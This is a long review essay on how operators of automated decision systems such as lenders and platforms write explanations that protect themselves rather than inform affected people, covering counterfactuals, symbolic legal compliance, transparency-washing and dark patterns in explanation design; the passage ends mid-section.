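# Explanations of automated decisions that protect the operator instead of informing the affected person

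## Who is an explanation of an automated decision for?

Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use software to make many decisions about people, such as whether to accept an application or remove a post, with little or no human involvement. An explanation of an automated decision describes why the system made that decision, or how it makes decisions in general. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a user whose post a platform removes. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system, and it usually writes the explanation too. Researchers in explainable AI, a field of computer science, develop methods for producing explanations, and some laws require operators to provide them. A good explanation can help the affected person find out what happened and do something about it. The operator also has its own purposes for an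 explanation, which can conflict with the affected person's.

### One refused loan

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it didn't have to justify the decision. It then said that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods, and agreed that this might seem unfair to an individual applicant. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes what Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman found after investigating for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults on record, and the lender had not looked at his income. His score was based on his age, sex, mother tongue and where he lived, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. In April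 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice as multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

The lender's second answer was true, since a statistical score did determine the outcome, but it was almost useless to the man who had asked.

Other people involved in a refused loan want different things from the explanation. The clerk who delivers the news needs one that will work in a face-to-face conversation with the customer. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, studied loan consultants at a large German bank who could not easily overrule the AI system's decisions but still had to get customers to accept them. A University of Passau account of earlier interviews with 60 loan consultants similarly describes consultants as having no say in a decision that they must make sound plausible.

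A lender's lawyer has to consider what an applicant might do with an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list the standard reasons operators withhold explanations: trade secrets, other people's privacy, and the risk that applicants will game the system. Liability is another reason. An auditor may care little about any single applicant. When customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits, the New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on the records of nearly 400,000 applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

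Engineers want explanations too, and for a while they were the main audience. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly went to engineers debugging the model, while very few reached the people affected by its decisions. The interviews are old now, but they help explain why so many explanation methods suit a reader who already knows the system and wants it to work.

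### The forms an explanation can take

A hypothetical lender gives applicants two points for every £1,000 of income and five for every year at their current address, subtracts 30 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000, four years at the same address and one missed payment gets 60 + 20 − 30 = 50 points, so the lender refuses the loan. It could explain the refusal in any of these ways.

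| Form | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| List of factors | "The main reasons were your income and a missed payment." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With an income of £55,000 you would have got the loan." |
| Purpose explanation | "We score applications so that we lend responsibly." |
| Mechanistic explanation | "You scored 60 for income and 20 for time at your address, and lost 30 for a missed payment. We lend at 100." |
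| Simplified model | "We generally refuse people who earn under £40,000 and have missed a payment." |

A list of factors names the inputs that mattered, sometimes with a weight for each. For complex models, software produces the list by estimating how much each input influenced the result. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for doing this. Bhatt and colleagues found that listing factors was by far the most common explanation technique.

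A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that works, but which change is smallest depends on how one compares a pound of income with a year at an address, so there are usually several true counterfactuals. Suppose the applicant would also have succeeded with fourteen years at the same address, or with £40,000 and no missed payment. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this multiplicity the Rashomon problem. Somebody has to choose which of the true statements the applicant gets.

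A purpose explanation, which researchers call "teleological", describes what the system is for. A lender's purpose explanation applies equally to every applicant, accepted or refused, so nobody can learn from it why a particular applicant was refused. A mechanistic explanation describes how the system got from the inputs to the result.

The rule in the last row of the table only approximates the real system. Someone with £45,000, four years at one address and one missed payment would read it and expect a loan, but the real system gives them 80 points and refuses. Real operators also use approximate rules. The consultants whom Mayer and colleagues studied had a single page of them to explain why the system rejected a loan.

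### One decision or the whole system

Researchers call an explanation of a single decision "local" and an explanation of the whole system "global". None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a global technique, although some studied them. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, point out that an operator can only describe the system in general before a decision, but afterwards can also give the reasons for that particular decision.

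An operator can answer a question about one decision with a description of the system. A bank's algorithm rejected a credit card applicant in Berlin who had a high income and a good credit rating. When the applicant asked about the refusal, the bank sent generic information about credit scoring, which left the applicant unable to challenge it, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023). The Berlin data protection authority fined the bank €300,000, as the city's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* confirms.

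How hard the specific answer is to give depends partly on the model. Some models are simple enough to read directly. Kim and Routledge use the weighted sum as their example:

$$y = \beta_0 x_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K$$

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, each *β* is the weight for that kind of fact, derived from the lender's data, and *y* is the score. The weights describe the whole system, and multiplying each one by the applicant's own figure gives an exact description of the one decision. The invented lender uses this kind of model. It is readable in principle, but Kim and Routledge note that a real one may have thousands of weights, and a complete list of them would not inform anyone.

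Other models, such as large neural networks, have no such readable form. For these, an operator can use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the decision. LIME, SHAP and most counterfactual generators work like this. They work on almost any model, and the operator can use them without disclosing the model. But because the explanation is produced separately from the decision, it may not match how the system works.

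### What an affected person can do with one

Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help the affected person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would change the result next time. Helping the person correct an error should be a separate, fourth aim.

Understanding a decision helps people plan. In the Apple Card case, one husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, and the customer service agent could not tell them why. The bank later gave the regulator the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, such as credit score, debts and missed payments. So the bank had these explanations or could produce them. The regulator concluded that the complainants' confusion was partly avoidable.

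To correct an error, a person has to see what information the operator holds about them. A Berlin credit agency held 27 false addresses and 13 false dates of birth for one person for more than two years, and it corrected them only after the person asked for their data, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Credit agency* entry. Counterfactual explanations are poorly suited to revealing such errors, as Huang and Grote argue. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" doesn't help someone who earns £50,000 and doesn't know that the lender has recorded £30,000. The version from Wachter and colleagues works better because it states the recorded income first.

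Contesting a decision means asking the operator to revoke or review it. Huang and Grote require only enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review, which then establishes whether the decision was wrong. The affected person still has to find the error before anyone will look, and some people never get enough information to do that. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, reported a €492,000 fine for a finance company that had given inadequate answers to creditworthy card applicants who asked why its algorithm had refused them.

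The remaining use of an explanation is to help the person get a better decision next time. Researchers call this recourse, and it means that the applicant accepts the rules and tries to meet them. After the Apple Card complaints, Apple and its partner bank started a programme that gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying down card debt. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had been approved by the time of the regulator's report in March 2021. Such advice can fail. It may ignore how one change affects another, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that it holds only if the lender's model stays the same until the applicant returns. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, has a deeper worry. A person who gets a counterfactual gains the power to reach a goal, but the operator gains power over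 that person, who has to follow instructions without being able to examine the reasons for them. Pamuk's example is a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents, who could hardly refuse, what to change in their lives if they want to keep their child.

A fifth use, which also concerns other people, is that an explanation can let someone notice discrimination. In the Finnish case, the sign of discrimination was that a woman with the same record would have got the credit. Recourse advice would never have revealed this, because good advice sticks to things people can change, and they can't change most of the characteristics that a lender must not use. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both purposes.

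Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A system might refuse a black woman who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man, so the test has to cover combinations of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test. Even then, the test can miss discrimination by a model that doesn't use race as an input but relies on postcodes in a segregated city. One person's counterfactual doesn't establish a pattern across a group, so an auditor needs records of many applicants, as the New York regulator had.

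### Why an operator might owe anyone an explanation

Kim and Routledge base a right to explanation on trust, one of several grounds philosophers have offered. People who accept a company's terms can't know what a learning system will later do with their data, because the company can't fully know it either. Their consent therefore has to rest on trust that the company will answer for what happens, and the company's readiness to explain afterwards is evidence that makes this trust reasonable. Kim and Routledge conclude that people harmed by a system are entitled to demand to know what happened and why, and that everyone else is entitled to ask for updates on how the company has used their data.

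Kim and Routledge argue that compensation can't replace an explanation, because without an explanation nobody can tell what needs putting right or who is responsible for it. That seems correct for people who have suffered harm, but it is less persuasive for people with no complaint, who might be sufficiently reassured by a trustworthy inspector's report.

A second line of argument starts from respect for people as agents. Huang and Grote trace it to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who grounds the right to an explanation in "informed self-advocacy". People need to know the rules well enough to pursue their goals under them and to object when a decision goes wrong. Arguments from legitimacy start from power and apply most clearly to governments. Pamuk discusses a United States policy, announced in March 2025, under which officials used an AI tool to review foreign students' social media accounts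 and revoked visas without showing the students any evidence or giving them grounds. Pamuk doubts that individual explanations would be enough in such cases, and wants governments to justify the whole system publicly, by standards that citizens have settled politically.

Some sceptics, Huang and Grote report, object that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a standard of openness that human institutions have never met. Others doubt that laypeople could use the information. Both objections have force against a demand to disclose the workings of a neural network, but much less against what the Finnish applicant needed. He needed a list of four facts about himself and a statement that two of them had each lost him the credit.

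### The party that writes the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone gains from a revealing explanation. For example, a company that builds a skin cancer detector wants the doctors who use it to see where it goes wrong. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. The standard example is a refused loan, where the applicant may use whatever the bank discloses to challenge the refusal. The explanation typically comes from the organisation that built and uses the system. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an organisation has no incentive to reveal how the system really works, and good reason to make its decisions hard to contest.

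The conflict between the operator's interests and the affected person's is not equally strong in every refusal. A lender whose real reason is a string of missed payments loses little by admitting it, and may win the customer back later. The conflict is sharpest when the real reason is a mistake or is unlawful, which is also when the affected person most needs to know it. But the affected person will find it hard to tell which kind of case theirs is. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes preparing an explanation as selecting part of what the system's records contain, and the recipient sees only that part. Svea Ekonomi gave its customer a true statement about statistical methods. He learned that his sex and language had decided the matter by taking his complaint to a public official.

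## What does an organisation gain by explaining its decisions?

An operator that explains its decisions has to pay to build and run the system that produces the reasons. It also risks disputes, since an unhappy applicant can challenge any reason it gives. Some operators prefer to say nothing, as Svea Ekonomi did at first, but those that do explain often benefit from it.

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. It lists eight purposes of transparency. Six, such as helping a developer find faults or letting a user challenge a decision, should benefit society broadly if the explanations are faithful, meaning they convey a true understanding and hide no important details. The other two benefit the company. An explanation can make users comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system, or lead them to do something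 the company wants, such as buying a recommended product. The paper is a short survey and doesn't measure how often companies explain decisions for either purpose.

### Calm, cover and secrecy

Explanations can reduce complaints and appeals by making people feel fairly treated. Complaints take up staff time, and an appeal may end with the operator reversing its decision. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) cites user studies in which adding explanations was enough to raise people's trust in automated decisions and their sense that the decisions were fair. Weller worries that even an empty explanation might soothe users.

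An explanation can also prevent complaints by being too vague to dispute. If a lender writes "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" instead of "We recorded two missed payments in March", the applicant has no specific fact to challenge. A company that tries out several refusal letters and keeps the one that brings the fewest phone calls may end up with the vaguest letter without intending to mislead anyone.

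Explaining a decision can also protect the operator legally. Where the law requires reasons, a letter explaining the decision is evidence that the operator gave them. But a revealing letter can also be used against the operator, for example in a discrimination claim. A cautious lawyer will therefore want a letter that meets the legal duty and includes as little else as possible.

A partial explanation also protects trade secrets, because the operator can explain a decision without disclosing the whole model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car insurer. If the insurer had to disclose its whole pricing model, competitors could use it without having paid to develop it. However, people who see only part of how a model works may misread it and act in ways that leave them worse off.

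Explaining decisions can improve an organisation's reputation, a gain that doesn't depend on any particular decision. Greene and colleagues suggest that a firm might offer explanations to show a symbolic commitment to fairer algorithms than its competitors', much as technology companies compete on privacy. Most of the people impressed by this will never receive an explanation, so the quality of the explanations hardly matters to them.

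Finally, an explanation can shift responsibility onto the affected person. A lender that advises a refused applicant to "improve your credit history" implies that the applicant's conduct caused the refusal and that the applicant must put it right. That may well be true, but the advice takes for granted that the lender's rule is sound and its records are correct. If the advice fails, the applicant also bears the loss. Greene and colleagues imagine a rejected job applicant who goes to business school on an employer's advice and still gets no interview, because the employer has changed its model in the meantime. They also warn that organisations can use algorithmic explanations as scapegoats to dilute their own responsibility for harm.

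### Selling the space next to the explanation

Greene and colleagues also ask why so few companies give consumers explanations, given how much research there is on producing them. Part of their answer is that explanations bring in no money, which they propose to change with advertising.

In the scheme Greene and colleagues propose, an employer's software rejects a job applicant and generates a reason, for example that experience with the programming language Python would have got the applicant an interview. The employer sends the reason to an "explanation platform", where advertisers bid for the space beside it. A company that sells Python courses wins, and the applicant sees its advertisement next to the reason. The employer and the platform share the revenue. Advertisers should pay well for this space, because someone who asks why they were rejected probably still wants the job, and the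 reason shows what they might buy to get it. The employer could also sell the explanations themselves as data. Greene and colleagues describe no company that runs such a scheme.

They see benefits in using advertising to pay for explanations. Most job seekers get little or no feedback. With an explanation, a rejected applicant would spend less time working out what to do next, and an advertisement for a relevant course might also help.

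The danger arises because many explanations can be true at once. Greene and colleagues invent an applicant called Sally, who would have got an interview if she had learned Python, had three more years of experience, or had an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python is probably her most practical option. But if business schools pay more per click, the employer earns more by telling her about the MBA.

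They ran a simulation to estimate how much such choices might be worth. They trained a model on a public set of German credit records, generated counterfactual explanations for 330 applicants, and scaled the results up to 75.5 million US credit card applications a year. They assumed that 2.56% of refused applicants would click on an advertisement, at $3.44 a click for most reasons and $34.40 for four lucrative ones, such as housing. They also assumed that accepted applicants would click less often and that their clicks would be worth less.

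| What the lender does | Advertising revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Uses the explanation software as it comes | $4.5 million |
| Favours reasons that advertisers pay more for | $9.4 million |
| Adds an unnecessary but lucrative reason to each explanation | $11.2 million |
| Refuses more applicants | $14.7 million |
| Adds lucrative reasons and refuses more applicants | $45.1 million |

The last figure is ten times the first, but it's less alarming than it looks. The revenues and prices imply that the lender went from refusing about one applicant in eight to about two in three, and each extra refusal brought in less than a dollar. Greene and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the lost lending income, and a lender would rarely give up a good customer for 88 cents. The second and third strategies are more believable because they cost the lender almost nothing. Adding a superfluous reason doesn't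 require a lie, since an applicant who follows all the advice will usually still succeed.

The small sums also make the proposal's hoped-for benefits less likely. At ordinary prices a refusal earns about nine cents, and Greene and colleagues put the revenue from the whole US credit card market at $1.6 million a year. That is unlikely to persuade a bank that fears a discrimination claim to explain its decisions. But the most expensive search terms in finance cost $320 a click, which would make a refusal worth about $8. That might well be enough to influence which true reason an applicant gets.

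### When the form of a duty replaces its substance

The legal gain is larger if courts and regulators accept an explanation without examining it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened with American laws against discrimination at work. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out her theory and applies it to privacy.

The process starts with a law that states a goal, such as equal opportunity, but doesn't define it. Companies' lawyers and personnel managers have to work out what the law requires, and they tend to treat it as a risk of being sued. They respond with visible measures, such as an anti-harassment policy or a complaints procedure, which other companies copy. Judges first mention these measures, later treat them as relevant evidence, and finally take their existence as a sign that the employer didn't discriminate. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity",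 because the organisations the law is meant to control end up shaping what it means. The policies and procedures are symbolic compliance if they look like obedience to the law but have little effect.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in employment law from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether each judge had used a policy or procedure as evidence of non-discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. Employers were much more likely to win when judges did this. An earlier analysis of the same opinions, *When Organizations Rule*, found that judges did this more often over time.

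In one case that Krieger and colleagues describe, Leopold v. Baccarat, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and it didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the first defect but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

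The statistics can't fully establish that deference caused the employers' victories. Krieger and colleagues controlled for many features of the cases, including the type of claim and the judge's politics, but a judge who already finds an employee's case weak may mention the company's policy as an extra reason to rule against the employee. This possibility accounts less easily for the individual cases.

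Waldman's evidence on privacy law comes from interviews, industry conferences, webinars and documents. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A deputy general counsel said that many privacy risk programmes he had seen dealt mostly with risks to the organisation, such as fines and lawsuits. These interviews show that the attitude exists, but not how common it is. Waldman also met privacy staff who worked hard for consumers.

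The best evidence is an outside assessor's first report on Google's privacy programme, covering late 2011 and early 2012. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the assessment after a settlement with Google. The report concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. In the redacted public version, the evidence cited for this conclusion was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions.

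Explanations of automated decisions suit this kind of compliance because an inspector can easily check that a company sent every refused applicant a letter with reasons in it. Checking whether the reasons were the real ones requires access to the model and the records. Regulators sometimes judge the content too, as the German authorities did when they fined companies for giving refused card applicants inadequate answers. Waldman also regards the process in privacy law as incomplete and reversible. Some formal measures do have an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that agreements with targets and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers among managers, while diversity training did little. People could see when a company missed a target.

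### Transparency-washing

A company can also use openness to influence which questions people ask about it. In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, Zalnieriute (2021) argues that technology companies draw attention to minor procedures and away from what they owe the public. "Transparency-washing" is modelled on "ethics-washing", which means talking about ethics to improve a company's image. Zalnieriute calls the underlying error "procedural fetishism". A company might publish more and more detail about how it handles data while nobody asks whether it should hold the data at all. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute extends the criticism to governments and argues that regulators and scholars have overlooked matters such as the exploitation of workers.

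Zalnieriute critiques how companies talk, which is a different kind of evidence from Krieger and colleagues' count of court opinions. *Platform Humanism and Internal Opacity*, a study of transparency reports, supports part of this critique. Online companies publish these reports to show how often governments ask them for users' data. The study finds that the texts accompanying the reports concentrate on legal requests and leave out how the companies themselves use the data.

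The criticism can go too far. Procedure helped the Finnish applicant, whose complaint led an ombudsman to find out how the lender had scored him. The charge of transparency-washing is most convincing when a company answers a question nobody asked instead of the obvious one.

### Good reasons to say less

Operators also have honest reasons to limit what they disclose. A payment company that told everyone exactly which signs of fraud it looks for would help thieves. Weller argues that full disclosure makes rules easier to game, and that companies would have less reason to develop new systems if they had to publish all their code and data. Limiting disclosure can also protect other people's privacy. Greene and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes use explanations to deduce sensitive facts about the people whose records trained the model.

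More information can even hurt the people who receive it. Weller illustrates this with a traffic puzzle in which six cars cross a network of roads and each journey takes 83 units of time. The drivers then learn of a connecting road. Each driver picks the quickest route, the shared roads fill up, and every journey now takes 92 units. This effect could matter where people compete for a fixed number of places and all respond to the same published rule. It has little bearing on a refused borrower who wants to know which debts the lender counted.

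*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about regulation using a mathematical model of two competing firms. In the model, a law that requires full explanations can leave both the firms and their customers worse off. This shows that the outcome is possible, but not how often it happens in real markets.

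Honest explanations can also benefit the organisation. The programme for rejected Apple Card applicants turned thousands of them into customers. A lender that tells people accurately what to fix gets better borrowers, some of whom come back. Waldman argues that protecting privacy can also be good for business because it builds trust. However, in the economic model of an online shop in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), stronger transparency always benefits the platform, while consumers gain in some conditions and lose in others.

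### Telling a reason from a pretext

Each of the honest reasons for withholding information covers only some facts, so one can check whether it covers the particular fact that an operator withholds. The risk of gaming justifies hiding things that people can fake. The Finnish applicant could not have faked his age, and he was unlikely to change his mother tongue to get a loan. An applicant who pays off a debt is not gaming the system either, because they really have become a safer borrower. Other people's privacy is no reason to hide from an applicant the income that the lender has recorded for them. Trade secrecy may protect the weights in a scoring model, but telling an applicant "we have your income as £30,000" reveals none of them. An operator that gives one of these reasons cannot use it to justify withholding everything.

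Another way to test an operator's reason for secrecy is to see whether it will share the information with a regulator in confidence. The regulator is neither a competitor nor a fraudster, so an operator with a genuine secret can still disclose it. In the Apple Card case, the bank gave the regulator its reasons for each complainant's result. This test only works if the regulator examines the records. An assessor who accepts the company's own account, as Google's appears to have done, can't tell a good reason from a pretext.

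Inconsistency may also reveal a pretext. Suppose a lender explains refusals that follow missed payments, but calls its model a trade secret whenever an applicant asks about postcodes. Each reply looks reasonable on its own, and only someone who could compare many of them would notice the pattern.

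## Which design features turn an explanation into a dark pattern?

Even an operator that gives only true reasons can arrange them so that few people find, understand or dispute them. Website designers call this kind of trick a *dark pattern*, meaning an interface designed to steer or deceive users for someone else's benefit.

The term "dark pattern" comes from *Dark Patterns*, a blog post by the designer Harry Brignull (2010). Brignull asked other designers for examples and offered a few, such as airlines that put insurance in a customer's basket without asking, and mailing lists that make people log in with a long-forgotten password before they can unsubscribe. Brignull wanted tricks that respectable companies use rather than outright scams, which are clumsy and easy to spot. The post also distinguished dark patterns, which take care and a good understanding of psychology, from "antipatterns",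 which are bad designs that come from laziness or mistakes.

Brignull's later list of types mixed tricks with the places where they occur, such as shopping baskets. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues proposed five categories based on the designer's strategy. They had gathered 118 examples over two months, mostly from social media and designers' blogs.

- **Nagging** keeps interrupting people. Instagram asked users to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK" as answers.
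- **Obstruction** makes a task harder than it needs to be. Customers of Stamps.com who wanted to close their accounts had to phone during business hours.
- **Sneaking** hides or delays information that people need. A banner for the Boston Globe advertised a subscription at 99 cents, and only the sign-up page revealed that this was a four-week trial.
- **Interface interference** makes some choices more prominent than others, or puts pressure on people to choose. An online shop showed a countdown for ordering in time for delivery within two to four weeks, but the timer started again when it reached zero.
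- **Forced action** makes people do one thing before they can do another. When an update was available, Windows 10 users couldn't shut down their computers without installing it.

Designers and journalists had picked out most of these examples as bad practice, so the collection shows which tricks exist but not how common they are.

### From shopping baskets to explanations

In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the five categories of dark patterns to explanations. They feared that a simple legal duty to explain would produce something like the tedious cookie settings on ad-funded websites. They argue that a designer can work against the reader through the wording of an explanation or the way the interface presents it.

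| Category | What it does to an explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts people who want an explanation or a setting | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" on an advertisement opens the explanation and also the advertiser's page |
| Obstruction | Makes the explanation hard to find or understand | A recommendation comes with pages of technical text about the software behind it |
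| Sneaking | Uses the explanation for a hidden purpose | A map app recommends a route "because it passes by the following stores" |
| Interface interference | Steers people towards settings that explain less | A financial advice app preselects "hide explanations" and presents this as a tidier screen |
| Forced action | Demands something before it gives a useful explanation | A shop shows the reasons for a recommendation only after the customer has placed an order |

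Obstruction has the most variants, and it matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Chromik and colleagues call pages of technical text "information overload", comparing them to the licence agreements that people accept without reading. With "hidden access", the decision has no link to the explanation next to it, so users have to find the explanation deep in their account settings. With "nested details", users first see a superficial reason, such as "you seem to be interested in fashion", and have to follow many links to learn more. With "hampered selection", users must turn on explanations separately for every product category.

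"Nebulous prioritisation" relies on wording alone. The operator names a few factors, introduces them with "factors such as", and doesn't say how it picked them. The hypothetical lender, which lends at 100 points and refused an applicant with 50, could tell this applicant that it had considered "factors such as your income and your time at your address". This is true, but it names only the two factors that earned the applicant points and leaves out the missed payment, which lost some. The phrase "such as" protects the lender from a charge of lying because it doesn't imply that the list is complete. Chromik and colleagues worry that operators could use this wording to conceal sensitive factors, such as a person's family or relationship status.

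Their main example of sneaking is "explanation marketing". An advertising service could explain an advertisement by showing the user earlier ones they had liked, so a request for a reason produces more advertising. Greene and colleagues later proposed something similar as a way to pay for explanations, although their scheme places the advertisement next to the reason. A company could also ask for feedback on its explanations, supposedly to improve them, and use the answers for other purposes.

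Interface interference can make an explanation too prominent as well as too faint. A box that covers half the page encourages people to close it. A website could also start a countdown on a guaranteed price when a customer opens the explanation of a booking recommendation.

In "forced data exposure", users must hand over more personal information, such as their social connections, to get a personal explanation instead of a generic one. A lender does need some information to verify who is asking before it discloses anyone's records, but a name and a date of birth are enough for that. Chromik and colleagues use the term "tit for tat" for cases like the shop that explains a recommendation only after a sale. The shop might claim that it doesn't yet have enough data to explain it earlier. Another forced action makes users close an explanation to see their results, and then treats this as a request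 never to see explanations again.

Chromik and colleagues expect that people who find explanations annoying will switch them off. If explanations are hidden, people who know that the law requires them for algorithmic decisions may conclude that no algorithm was involved.

These patterns are all possibilities. The paper is a short workshop contribution that doesn't measure how common they are or test them on anyone. Most of its examples come from everyday apps, such as route planners and shopping apps. A refused loan applicant may only ever see one letter, so its wording matters more to them than pop-ups and countdowns.

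A later review, *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024), covers 27 articles on harmful designs. It similarly concludes that an explanation can deceive through its phrasing, for instance by sounding more certain than the system is, or through its presentation, for instance by highlighting some parts so that readers overlook others. It also describes a study that suggests how well obstruction can work, though the study concerned a privacy setting. To keep their chat history but stop the company from training future models on it, ChatGPT users had to find a request hidden in a page of frequently asked questions, and none of the study's participants managed to do so.

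### The clerk who doesn't know

Chromik and colleagues briefly describe their hardest case, a bank's system that assesses a customer. To protect the bank's reputation, the system shows the bank clerk only the reasons that the customer can't contest.

Suppose the hypothetical lender also subtracts 40 points from anyone who lives in certain postcodes, a rule it would not like to see in a newspaper. A customer from one of these postcodes earns £50,000, has lived at the same address for six years and has missed one payment. Adding up the points for income, address, missed payment and postcode gives

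$$100 + 30 - 30 - 40 = 60,$$

so the lender refuses the loan. The clerk's screen shows one reason, the missed payment. The customer remembers missing it and has nothing to dispute. But with a perfect payment record the customer would have scored 90, and the lender would still have refused. Without the postcode rule the score would have been 100, enough for the loan. The customer may now wait for years until the missed payment disappears from the record, apply again, and get another refusal.

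The clerk believes what is on the screen, so nobody is lying, and that sincerity makes the explanation more convincing than a letter. The clerk can't answer follow-up questions because they know nothing more. A clerk who has only a page of general rules, like the consultants Mayer and colleagues studied, can't tell whether the page leaves out an embarrassing reason.

The case doesn't fit neatly into the five categories. Sneaking comes closest, since the bank hides relevant information, but the bank hides it first from its own employee, and the customer may never see an interface. The explanation is also short, specific, prompt and true, so someone who inspected it for the features in the table would find nothing wrong.

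The applicant could expose the problem by asking, "Would I have got the loan if I hadn't missed that payment?" The correct answer is no, but the clerk could only give that answer with a tool from the bank that recalculates the score with one fact changed.

The bank might have left out the postcode because it decided to show clerks only the things that customers can change, and few people will move house to get a loan. That would justify leaving the postcode out of advice on how to succeed next time. But presenting the missed payment as the reason for the refusal would still be unjustified, because a customer who had paid on time would also have been refused.

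### Too long or too short

Many systems that learn from data have hundreds of inputs. An operator that lists them all overwhelms the reader, while one that lists only a few may give a false picture of how the system works. Chromik and colleagues count both as dark patterns. They don't resolve the dilemma, but ask for studies of which explanations help people most.

There is some evidence that short explanations mislead even when nobody has chosen their contents for effect. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared several forms of explanation and tested what people could do with them. Lists of factors made people think they knew how to get a different result when they didn't. Such a list names the factors but not the values they would need to have. The applicant who scored 50 might learn that the main reasons were income and a missed payment, find a job that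 pays £40,000 instead of £30,000, and apply again, but the higher income would raise the score only to 70.

Counterfactual explanations helped people see what to change but didn't significantly improve their understanding. The researchers warn that operators could use them to withhold information and divert attention. Explanations of how the whole algorithm worked helped with both understanding and action, but an operator can only give these if its algorithm is simple enough to describe. The results were preliminary.

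So length is a poor test of an explanation, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. A better test is how the operator decided what to omit. A defensible rule would be to give the reasons that made the most difference to this decision, say how many others there were, and offer the rest on request. Under that rule the clerk's screen would have shown the postcode first. The operator should also set the rule before it knows which reasons will matter most, and apply it to everyone, so that it can't adjust the rule whenever the result is embarrassing.

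This needn't make letters longer. "Of the 200 factors we consider, these three lowered your score the most, and you can ask us for the others" is about as long as a vague sentence containing "factors such as". The applicant then knows that the list is incomplete and how the lender chose it.

An operator can also put a short explanation first and link to a longer one. This differs from nested details when the short version contains the decisive reason, because readers can then learn it without clicking. Most people will never reach a decisive reason that is four links away.

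The rule is harder to apply to complex models, where the factors that "made the most difference" depend on the method of measurement. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that explanations can differ even when the model and the data are the same. An honest operator might therefore send different short lists to two applicants with identical records. Stating the method helps somewhat, because an auditor can then repeat the calculation.

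### Harm that nobody planned

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, reserve "dark pattern" for deliberate trickery. They argue that an explanation's unintended harmful effects, such as too much trust in a system or an inflated idea of what it can do, need a separate name, and call them *explainability pitfalls*. Ehsan and Riedl think the distinction helps designers, who can't look out for a problem they have no word for. They also warn that good intentions are no excuse, because the people affected may never notice the harm, so someone has to look for it.

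Their example is an experiment reported in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), with 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people from an online labour market who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped under a dome on another planet, dependent on robots to fetch their food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves and differed only in how they commented on them. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

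The numbers were the robot's actual estimates of how good each possible move was. The robot used them to choose, but they didn't show why one move was better than another. The researchers included them as a baseline and didn't expect them to impress anyone.

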